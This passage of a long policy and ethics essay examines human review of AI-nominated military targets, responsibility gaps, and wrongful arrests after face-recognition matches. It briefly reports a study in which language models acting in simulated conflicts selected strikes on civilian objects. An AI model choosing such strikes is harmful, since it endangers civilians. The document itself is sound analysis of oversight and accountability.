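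Human advisers may influence people about as much as machines do. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced an imaginary wartime choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. The adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer only because they were asked again.

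If people defer to any adviser, human or software, replacing a staff officer with software won't necessarily make any single decision worse. It could still make a war worse, because a fault in a widely used model can mislead every headquarters that uses it on the same day, while a staff officer with bad judgment misleads only one.

All the military participants in these studies were cadets, not experienced targeting officers, and none had several hundred more cases waiting. The studies show that trained people can resist bad advice when they have the evidence in front of them, but not that officers keep doing so late in a shift, after hundreds of targets.

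### When approval is the only option

Software can weaken a human check by limiting the reviewer's options as well as by producing targets too fast. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how limited options affect people's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants, recruited online, oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video the drone got into difficulty, for instance because of bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do.

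The screen always displayed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one, and they could also reject them all. In the first nine videos, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

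People who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those who could choose from two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The one-action group also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. They made faster and better decisions, as expected when the only available action was the right one. They rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions.

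Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, so people who felt less responsible themselves did not hold the developer more responsible. If officers react the same way, a product that leaves them little choice could reduce the number of people who feel responsible for a strike, even though its designers made more of the decision.

An officer who can only approve or reject a target is somewhat like someone in the one-action group, except that rejecting a doubtful building may save the people inside it, whereas rejecting the action could not save the drone. The officer has a real choice only if superiors accept refusals and there is time to find grounds for them. If a commander complains about every rejection, or the next entry arrives in 72 seconds, the officer is in much the same position as someone in that group.

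The study has several limits. Nobody could get hurt, and the participants were not experts in flying drones or overseeing them. Faas and colleagues did not ask about the organisation that deployed the drone, which would correspond to the government buyer. The AI's restrictions were also faultless until the last video, so the results can't show how people treat software that is often wrong. Most importantly, the study measured how responsible people felt, and people can feel innocent and still be to blame. Those feelings matter here if people who feel less responsible also check less carefully, which is plausible but which the experiment did not test.

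A Belgian study found a similar result among military participants. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI.

### Does approval amount to control?

At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none representing the Pentagon or a supplier. Their warning is consistent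 with the experiments, but it is a judgment about the risk, not a measurement of how American officers perform.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that people who trust human approval often have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false, and did not report it to his superiors. But he had a single, extraordinary alarm to think about, while a targeting officer may have a list of 1,000 targets on which a mistaken target looks like all the others.

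Lyngaas reports that American law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process the military may use AI. In July 2026, three House members from both parties introduced a bill that would add such a limit. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI. In the bakery case, the photograph of the queue would have been such a source.

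This is a better rule than requiring only a human signature, because the reviewer must look at something the software did not produce. It may be hard to apply, since it is unclear whether an intercepted call still counts as a non-AI source if software translated it, or a video if software picked out the relevant minute. The rule would also take staff time, and at 1,000 targets a day an army might satisfy it with another hurried check.

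Speed matters in war because the side that decides faster has an advantage, and delay can cost lives. A missile launcher in the open may fire or drive away within minutes. The argument for speed is weak for buildings, because a suspected weapons store will usually still be there tomorrow, though its contents may not be. An armed force could therefore require a long review of fixed targets and keep the short one for emergencies. If it gives buildings the same 72 seconds as launchers, it can't blame the enemy's speed for mistakes about buildings.

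### Could machines make the checks better?

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and should redesign it rather than abandon it. Under its proposal, governments would decide in advance which judgments must stay with people, and use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up targeting.

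Software could, for example, block an entry from being forwarded until someone has opened the most recent image. It could also flag a building whose file contains conflicting evidence, or search for signs of civilian use before anyone sees the rating. These checks would deliberately slow the process, and any of them might have saved the people in the bakery.

The time savings could be large. Twenty reviewers working eight hours each have 160 hours, or just under ten minutes per target for 1,000 targets. If software correctly picked out 900 easy cases that needed only two minutes each, those would take 30 hours, leaving 130 hours for the 100 hard cases, or 78 minutes each. The same 20 people could then review each hard case more carefully than in the hour per target assumed at the start of this calculation.

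Sorting cases this way works only if the software can recognise the hard ones. A wrong answer with low confidence will go to a person, but a model that misidentifies the bakery with high confidence will put it in the easy pile, where it gets two minutes of review. A second model might catch the mistake, but probably not if it was trained on similar data or relies on the same old photograph. People are still useful because they notice things outside the data. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps realised changing weather was making an algorithm perform worse, and worked with the developers to improve it.

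Too many warnings can also backfire. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research in several fields, describes how medical staff who receive too many alerts begin to ignore them. Long explanations can have a similar effect, because overloaded people may accept a recommendation without reading the reasons for it. A flag might get an officer's attention if it appeared on one target in ten, but probably not if it appeared on nearly every target.

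The most serious doubt is whether commanders would use the time the software saves to review hard cases or fill it with more targets, in which case the review wouldn't improve. The 18th Airborne Corps could have kept a few hundred of those 2,000 posts for people who try to prove the software wrong, but Army leaders talked instead about making 1,000 decisions an hour.

An armed force could test this in exercises. The 18th Airborne Corps already ran regular exercises with Maven, as part of a 90-day cycle of development and testing. Organisers could hide known mistakes among the nominated targets, such as 50 bakeries and clinics with a high rating, and count how many the officers catch when they have one minute, ten minutes or an hour for each target. Half the officers, chosen at random, would use software that flags doubts. If the hopeful view is right, those officers should catch more of the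 mistakes than the others without rejecting many more of the genuine targets, even at the end of a long shift.

Wartime records would also help if they showed how long each review took, what material the officer opened, and whether the software's identification of the target later proved correct. The share of nominations that officers reject is much less informative, because a 99 percent approval rate could mean that the software is excellent or that the officers have stopped checking.

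## If human review fails, is anyone responsible?

Suppose an inquiry into the bakery strike finds that the analyst had 20 seconds to check each entry, with several hundred more entries waiting. Nobody could have studied the photograph of the queue in that time. The commander relied on her check, as his procedures allowed, and the engineers who trained the model had never heard of the town. Each of them has an excuse that may be true, so the case looks like a responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame for the eleven deaths.

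### The argument for a gap

The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from a rule for ordinary machines. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do, and so accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

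Machines that learn don't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stuck for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn in that building, so neither had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this reasoning to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. His argument runs roughly as follows:

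1. It is wrong to use a weapon if, typically, nobody can be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because they could neither control nor predict what an autonomous weapon would do.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon chose its own target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

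Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. For the second premise, he compares programmers to parents, whom we don't blame for what their children do after leaving home. He adds that manufacturers who disclose that a weapon may hit the wrong targets seem to pass the responsibility to whoever uses it anyway.

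The third premise is the hardest to defend, since an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but thinks it fails once a weapon makes its own choices. He defends the fourth premise by arguing that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and that no foreseeable machine could suffer in a way that would satisfy a grieving family. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but don't understand enough to bear the blame.

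The fifth premise is undefended, and it is doubtful because somebody bought the weapon, wrote the rules for its use and decided how many people would supervise it.

### When a person approved the target

Sparrow expected human approval to avoid the problem until combat became too fast for people. But he also described a case much like Maven, in which a fighter pilot sees icons that a computer has marked as friend or foe and fires at one of them. He asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the marking was wrong. Matthias would probably say no, at least in some cases, because he thinks people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow.

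The argument has to be changed to fit the bakery case, because its third premise is false there. The commander approved that building and the bomb hit it, so he did control what the weapon struck. His excuse is ignorance, which works only if he was not to blame for being ignorant.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes how approval is supposed to work. Software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, an officer watches the video and sees no weapon, and nobody gets hurt. Wood and Rebera also warn that officers may lack the understanding, time or mental capacity to intervene, and they treat judgment as a finite resource. If the officer has three seconds and 40 more flags to review, the case is close to the one that worried Matthias, even though the software doesn't fire a weapon.

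Matthias's reasoning is also weaker for a model that stops learning before an army uses it. Testers can run the model on thousands of known cases and count its mistakes. Matthias thought such statistics didn't help, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. Although the statistics can't rule out errors, a person who knows the error rate knows what risk they are taking and can be responsible for taking it.

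### Control over a risk

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) builds a reply on this point. Under its definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations if he gave a certain order, and would not happen without that order. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone therefore controls whether there is a drone in the area that might bomb the wrong people. He doesn't control whether it bombs a particular group of soldiers, though, because in a similar situation it might have bombed others or nobody.

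Himmelreich compares this with a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer cannot control which one dies but is plainly responsible. Since a commander may have good intentions, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who orders a risky attempt to save a climber, in which the climber and a ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong but still has to explain why the risk was worth taking.

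The reply is even stronger for human review. An officer who allows one minute per target can know that some mistakes will get through, even without knowing which. So can an official who chooses the software. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated conflicts in which language models chose the actions. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Google's Gemini-2.5 selected 0.90. Those models are now old, and nobody had adapted them for military use, so the figures are weak evidence about Maven. But if an official had such results for two current models, choosing between them would also mean choosing how many bad nominations the reviewers would have to catch.

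Himmelreich shows that the commander has something to answer for, but leaves open when the commander is also to blame. Every commander who orders an attack, however careful, controls some risk to civilians, so blame depends on how much risk is acceptable.

### How much error is tolerable?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, answer with a comparison to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard, which Simpson and Müller call a tolerance level, such as carrying vehicles of up to five tons for 100 years. If the bridge collapses under a four-ton lorry, an engineer, an inspector or a regulator is to blame. But perhaps nobody is to blame if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, and protecting against such floods would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

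Simpson and Müller apply the same idea to autonomous weapons. Regulators have to set the required reliability, engineers have to meet it, and commanders have to use the weapon only in the conditions it was built for. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone does their part, the weapon may still kill some civilians without anyone being to blame, but they deny that this makes it wrong to use.

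The standard requires the risk to civilians on the other side to be lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as is technically feasible. Reducing the total number of deaths is not enough. Suppose 20 million people each face a one in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but raises the risk for one million people to one in 100,000. Simpson and Müller reject the second policy because it makes those million people worse off for the benefit of others.

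For a decision-support system, the standard would have to cover the software and its reviewers together, and all the strikes they lead to. If fewer people die per strike but there are so many more strikes that total deaths still rise, the system fails the standard unless an all-human force would have been just as dangerous.

A weakness of this view is that the people who bear the risk have no say in the standard. The families near the bakery can't vote in the country whose air force bombed it. Simpson and Müller would have public authorities set the standard, but a ministry that wants more targets has an interest in a lenient one, and it can keep the test results secret.

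### Does every death need someone to blame?

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that includes demanding explanations, correcting behaviour and imposing restrictions, and he thinks people can extend parts of it to machines. After the bakery strike, the air force could correct the model or withdraw it. That might prevent another mistake, but it wouldn't give the families an answer from anyone who understood what had happened to them.

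John Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some of them may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option seriously wrongs somebody, and making them is a heavy burden. Leaving a few of these choices to machines might spare people that burden. A hospital with too few ventilators is a plausible example. The bakery case is not, because the right answer was in the file. Some military decisions are closer to Danaher's cases, such as whether to attack a missile launcher next to a house. Even then, the burden is useful, because an army that finds killing easier may kill more people.

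Whether there is a responsibility gap also depends on what people want from responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of gap. In a culpability gap, nobody is a fair target of blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain to others, or even to themselves, why they acted as they did. In a public accountability gap, officials can't give citizens such an explanation. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't carry it out.

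The bakery strike could involve all four gaps. If the analyst had no time, she may not be culpable. She can't explain why the software rated the building so highly, and neither can the minister who has to answer questions about it in parliament. The engineers may never have thought of protecting bakeries as their job. Measures that close one gap can leave the others open, as when the government pays compensation but no one can explain the strike.

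Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would give the families someone to question and perhaps punish, but it would not make a general guilty of something she could not have foreseen or prevented. The proposal is useful mainly because a general who has signed has a strong reason to ask, before anything goes wrong, how long each review takes.

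### Many hands and the nearest human

Large organisations often have too many candidates for blame. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, described this problem of many hands in 1980, with government officials in mind. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because they may not have been able to prevent what happened. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the careful and the careless alike. He preferred to examine each official's contribution, including what the official knew and could have done.

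Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem of who is responsible for autonomous weapons, because it already distributes responsibility among people at different levels. The chain is a good guide to who had which duty, but it leaves out the developer and the integrator, and it works only if the armed force applies it to senior people. An article summarised by Adam Mickiewicz University argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how militaries actually assign responsibility and to the incentives commanders face.

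In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, an article fiercely critical of Israel's conduct, Radeljić (2026) argues that spreading responsibility among designers, engineers, military controllers and politicians becomes a way of evading it. Intent is hard to prove from outside, and responsibility can also be evaded unintentionally if each office keeps records only of its own part.

When blame does fall on someone, it may fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over what went wrong absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators,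 who thought a valve was closed when it was stuck open. But the light on their panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

The bakery analyst could easily end up in the same position. Her name is in the log next to "approved", but the name of the person who set the pace may not be. If the inquiry only disciplines her, the next analyst will have the same 20 seconds. Faas and colleagues found that people with only one option felt little responsibility, and that feeling may therefore be partly accurate.

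Operators can still be to blame. An analyst who has five minutes to check a target and spends them on her phone is at fault. One who certifies for months that she has verified targets when she knows she hasn't may be at fault too. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she could have objected, what would have happened to her if she had, and whether her superiors already knew she wasn't verifying them.

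### Tracing responsibility back

If nobody could have reviewed the bakery properly on the day, somebody may still be responsible for that situation. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing". A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but she is responsible for the crash because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. If someone secretly drugged her tea, that person is responsible instead. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends the idea from one person's earlier choices to the groups who design and use a machine.

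In the bakery case, responsibility could fall on whoever decided how many entries the analysts had to clear, how many analysts there were, and what score an entry needed. That may be one officer or several people in different offices. Each is responsible only if they had a real choice and knew, or had good reason to find out, that the reviewers could not keep up.

Manuel Vargas, a philosopher of responsibility, has objected that tracing often fails because people couldn't have foreseen where their choice would lead when they made it. This is a serious problem for tracing responsibility to a student who contributed to an image-recognition method years before anyone put it in a weapon, but much less so for an officer who sets the pace of review and can work out the time per target with simple arithmetic.

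In the earlier example of 1,000 nominated targets, a good review let 10 wrong ones through and a poor review let through 80. If exercises have shown that reviewers need ten minutes per target to get the better result and get the worse one with only one minute, an officer who knows this and allows one minute is responsible for accepting the 70 extra mistakes, even though nobody can tell which they are. If the exercises never took place, whoever should have ordered them is the person to ask why.

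**When the enemy forces the pace.** Missiles are hitting a city, and the launchers will move in ten minutes. A commander approves targets after a glance at each, and one turns out to be a fuel lorry. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case in which a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will be. Jim chooses, but the responsibility leads back to the captain who created the dilemma. Part of the responsibility for the commander's mistake could likewise lead back to the enemy. Himmelreich's reply also applies only to commanders who had a real alternative to taking the risk.

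Hurry excuses failed review only to the extent that the enemy caused the hurry. Sparrow described in 2007 how each side's faster weapons push the other to remove human checks, so a ministry can foresee the pressure and train reviewers for it. If it planned for a war with 1,000 targets a day but had only enough reviewers for 100, most of the shortage was its own choice. The excuse also doesn't apply to the bakery, because the enemy's missiles didn't make it an urgent target.

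Reviews can become very short without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose the software nominates 50 targets a day at first. One office lowers the threshold to find more launchers, another moves half the analysts to a different front, and a software update speeds up nominations. Each decision is sensible, but a year later the software nominates 600 targets a day and analysts spend 20 seconds reviewing each one.

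This case comes closest to a real gap in responsibility, but people can be responsible for what they fail to notice as well as for what they choose. A US Army regulation quoted by Himmelreich makes commanders responsible for everything their command "does or fails to do". That duty comes with the role and doesn't settle who deserves blame, but it identifies who should have been watching the backlog. If no one had that task, those who set up the process should have given it to someone. There may still be a few weeks before anyone could reasonably have noticed the problem, and perhaps nobody is to blame for deaths in that time, but that excuse no longer holds once the first analyst complains.

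A company might tell the ministry that a 20-second human check is enough because a second model catches 95 percent of wrong entries, without mentioning that it tested that model only on clear, recent images. If the commander sets the pace of review based on that claim, the company bears much of the responsibility for the mistakes that get through. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about pilots, who have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot did nothing wrong, those people can be responsible for an accident. The company's share would be smaller if it had disclosed its test conditions, much as Sparrow thought disclosure protects a manufacturer.

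The ministry still shares responsibility if it could have checked the promise, for example by planting known mistakes in an exercise. An armed force that would never accept a new missile based only on the manufacturer's tests has little excuse for accepting targeting software that way. Even if the 95 percent figure were true, reviewers would still have to catch five of every 100 wrong entries, and the ministry needed to ask whether they could do that in 20 seconds.

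### What control over a fast system requires

Tracing is a way of looking back after a death, but the theory of meaningful human control applies the same idea in advance, to the design of systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may have too little information or may only press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

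Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people in charge and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, it must indicate that children are at a target if, and only if, they are there. It must do this across a range of situations, because it could get a single case right by luck. Researchers found that an image classifier that had told wolves from huskies very well was relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

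"The system" here includes the people and procedures as well as the software, so the condition can be tested for targeting. An examiner could take the bakery file, add or remove the photograph of the queue, and see whether the decision changes. If analysts approve the strike either way because they never reach the photograph, the process fails the test, although a human approved every target. It would fail even if the building had been a weapons store, because the approval would have been right only by luck.

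The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it does and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An analyst who has never seen the error rates doesn't meet this condition, but an officer who sets the pace of review could, if the officer knows how many mistakes reviewers miss at that pace and has the authority to slow it down. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check reasonably easy.

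For a fast system, these conditions would probably mean a limit on approvals. If tests show that reviewers need 20 minutes per target to catch most mistakes, 20 people working eight hours can review 480 targets a day. If the software nominates more, the rest have to wait. A named officer would have to approve any exception, such as a shorter check for missile launchers, and the log would record that decision next to the analyst's approval.

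The theory doesn't set a standard for how reliable the tracking has to be. Designers must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, which again raises the question of who decides what risk civilians should bear. The theory also allows that people can have meaningful control over a system and use it for bad ends. If a government is willing to kill one civilian for every nine fighters, a system that reliably delivers that ratio may satisfy both conditions, and the wrong then lies in the government's decision.

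Someone can still be responsible when meaningful control is lost. By Himmelreich's definition, a commander whose reviewers can't respond to the evidence still controls whether the strikes go ahead. If he knows about the problem and could pause the strikes on buildings without putting anyone in danger, he is to blame for continuing.

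## Is responsibility different when the system watches people?

The bakery strike killed eleven people, and the analyst's name was in the log, so investigators would know where to begin. Surveillance rarely leaves such a record. Suppose an agency buys location records that a phone app collected from a nurse. Another office adds her social media posts, a language model summarises everything, and a program flags her for a closer look because her score is just above the threshold. At the border, an officer sees the flag and questions her for two hours, and she misses her flight. The same thing happens on every trip for years, and nobody tells her why.

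Each step may be lawful, and everyone involved may have done their job properly. The nurse's loss is small compared with a death, but the same program may flag thousands of others, and people who hear about it may stay away from a protest or a clinic. Unlike the bakery case, where somebody made a mistake about a building, her case may involve no mistake and no single decision that a court could review.

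### False alarms

Searching a whole population for a few suspects produces many errors even when the software is very accurate. Suppose software screens a million people, 100 of whom are real suspects, and it flags 99 percent of the suspects and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 suspects and about 1,000 other people, so only about 9 percent of the people flagged are suspects. An officer who mistakes the 99 percent detection rate for the chance that a flagged person is a real suspect overestimates that chance by a factor of 11.

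Raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed suspects. Suppose it cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent, but the software finds only 80 of the suspects. About 100 innocent people are flagged instead of 1,000, and 20 suspects escape instead of one. Which threshold is better depends on what happens to the people flagged. In a search for bombers, 1,000 false flags may be acceptable if each leads to an hour of desk work that the person never notices, but they are not acceptable if each leads to an arrest.

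The supplier may set a default threshold, but the buyer can usually insist on another, and the buyer decides what a flag leads to. Most of the harm falls on people who have no say in either choice. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* points out that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a flag more than for acting on a false one. Missing a bomber can end an analyst's career, but making a nurse miss a flight won't, so agencies left to themselves will probably set the threshold too low.

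### Arrests after a face match

Face recognition has produced the best-documented errors, because an arrest, unlike a flag at the border, leaves a court file. The software turns a face into numbers and looks for stored photos with similar numbers. Florida police share a system with about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photos, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). If the software mistook one photo in a million for the suspect, a single search would still find about 40 lookalikes, and the real suspect might not be in the database.

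Yu and Wessler, in *More than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match, the earliest in 2019. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of the people arrested. By September 2026 Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Most of the known victims are Black. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police make, and some police dispute individual cases. New York's police, for example, deny having made any false arrests based on matches, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*.

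The real number is probably higher, because police don't always reveal that they used the software. AI Incident Database's *Incident 815*, based on a Washington Post investigation, describes defendants who never learned that face recognition had contributed to their arrest. In Kentucky, a detective matched a bank video to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, but wrote in the criminal complaint only that he had found the photo using "investigative tools", according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. Osorio, who is not among Yu and Wessler's 14, had been at work in Nebraska that day.

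Robert Dillon's case shows how a weak match can look like strong evidence. In 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to Dillon's lawsuit, an officer used a phone to photograph the security video as it played on a screen, and an investigator ran the grainy photo through facial recognition software. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that the software returned Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away, with a score of 93 percent. Such a score measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability that Dillon was the man.

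A restaurant employee then picked Dillon out of a photo lineup. That did little to confirm the match, because the software had chosen him for his resemblance to the suspect, and the other photos in a lineup usually show people who look less like the suspect. Yu and Wessler trace at least seven wrongful arrests to such lineups. The House bill that would require a source other than AI for military targets could fail in the same way if the second source only covers targets the software has already selected.

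The better evidence suggested that Dillon was not the suspect. An employee had called the suspect a regular customer, and a search of number-plate cameras had not found Dillon's vehicles near the town. The detective left both facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

Better software would not have prevented every one of these arrests. The Florida Trib reports that Jacksonville deputies arrested a supermarket manager, Nick, for soliciting a child online. The software had correctly identified Nick in the photos the offender sent, but the offender had taken them from the internet and passed them off as photos of himself. As in the Barisha strike, people drew the wrong conclusion from a correct detection.

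### "Only a lead"

Suppliers tell police not to rely on a match alone. Clearview AI sells searches of more than 50 billion images from the public internet. Under its March 2026 terms, attached to the City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026), search results are "indicative and should not be considered definitive". Customers must verify them independently before using them in any legal process, and Clearview "assumes no responsibility or liability" if users break the terms. The shared Florida system has a similar rule, and the Jacksonville sheriff has said he would throw out of his office anyone who offered a match as grounds for an arrest.

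In at least five of seven early cases, police made the arrest despite explicit warnings that a match was not enough, according to an ACLU submission cited in Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. The Washington Post found that investigators had skipped basic steps, such as checking an alibi, in all eight cases it studied.

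The arrest of Angela Lipps, the grandmother in that headline, comes close to a controlled comparison, because two police departments had the same match from the same supplier and only one acted on it. Clearview's software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to her lawsuit, the police in West Fargo declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. The police in neighbouring Fargo obtained a warrant, and she spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors dropped the case. SlashGear's *Police AI Led To The Arrest Of A Woman For Crimes* reports that Fargo's then police chief said the case did not rest solely on the match. His successor said Tennessee had held her on a probation violation, which may explain part of the delay.

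This suggests that the buyer's rules matter more than the supplier's warning. After a 2024 settlement, Detroit stopped its officers from seeking a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo lineup. Searches there have fallen by 91 percent since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost, but it shows how much a department can change its own use of the same technology.

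Individual officers are responsible too. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that a Reno officer testified that he took full responsibility for arresting a man without corroboration. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's suit against the Kentucky detective go ahead, holding that police may not arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". But officers rarely act alone. In Nick's case a judge signed the warrant and prosecutors pursued the charges. In an Ohio murder case, both police employees involved in a Clearview search testified that nobody had ever trained them in face recognition, according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*.

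The warning would excuse Clearview almost completely if police normally heeded it. Clearview AI (2020) told Congress, through its lawyers, that it knew of no false identification that had led to an arrest. After so many publicised cases, any supplier of face recognition can now foresee that some customers will ignore the warning.

Clearview's marketing also works against its terms. In the North Port papers, the company states that its algorithm is more than 99 percent accurate across all demographics. According to a footnote, that figure comes from tests on images such as mugshots and visa photos, which are much clearer than most security video. In an undated brochure, Clearview AI offers to help agencies with "manpower and resource deficiencies". A department that buys the software because it has too few detectives is less likely than others to have one free to verify the results.

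Unlike the maker of a bomb, Clearview also keeps some control after the sale. It runs the searches on its own service, and its terms allow it to audit customers it suspects of misuse and suspend their accounts. It could require officers to record their independent evidence before they export a result. Lipps is suing the city and the detective, not Clearview. But if a supplier could easily make misuse harder and doesn't, it is partly responsible for the arrests that follow.

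### When analysts were scarce

Clearview's offer to make up for missing staff is part of a much larger change. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a policy institute, imagines a National Security Agency linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects, a skill so rare that the agency would use her only for its most important targets. An AI system that handles every dialect at once removes that limit, and listening to one more person costs almost nothing.

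The number of agents used to severely limit how many people a government could watch. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to spy on civil rights groups and anti-war demonstrators and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. At that rate, about 67 files per agent, keeping files on 300 million people would have taken 4.5 million agents.

When lawmakers allow an agency to collect some kind of record, they weigh its usefulness against the intrusion they expect, which depends on how many records the agency's staff can read. If software can suddenly read all of them, the same law permits a much greater intrusion. An official can then correctly say that the law allows the programme, although no legislature decided that a programme of that size was acceptable.

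A shortage of agents was never a reliable protection, however. The Army had few, and they still chose to watch people who were marching for civil rights. Automated analysis can also reduce scrutiny, if software discards a million irrelevant messages that a person would otherwise have had to read. And lawmakers can amend a law that new technology has made outdated, so the argument is weaker where they have known about the change for years and left the law alone.

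### Data the government can buy

The clearest example is American agencies buying commercial data. Phone apps collect records of where people go and what they read, and data brokers sell those records. According to Just Security, US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, and several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

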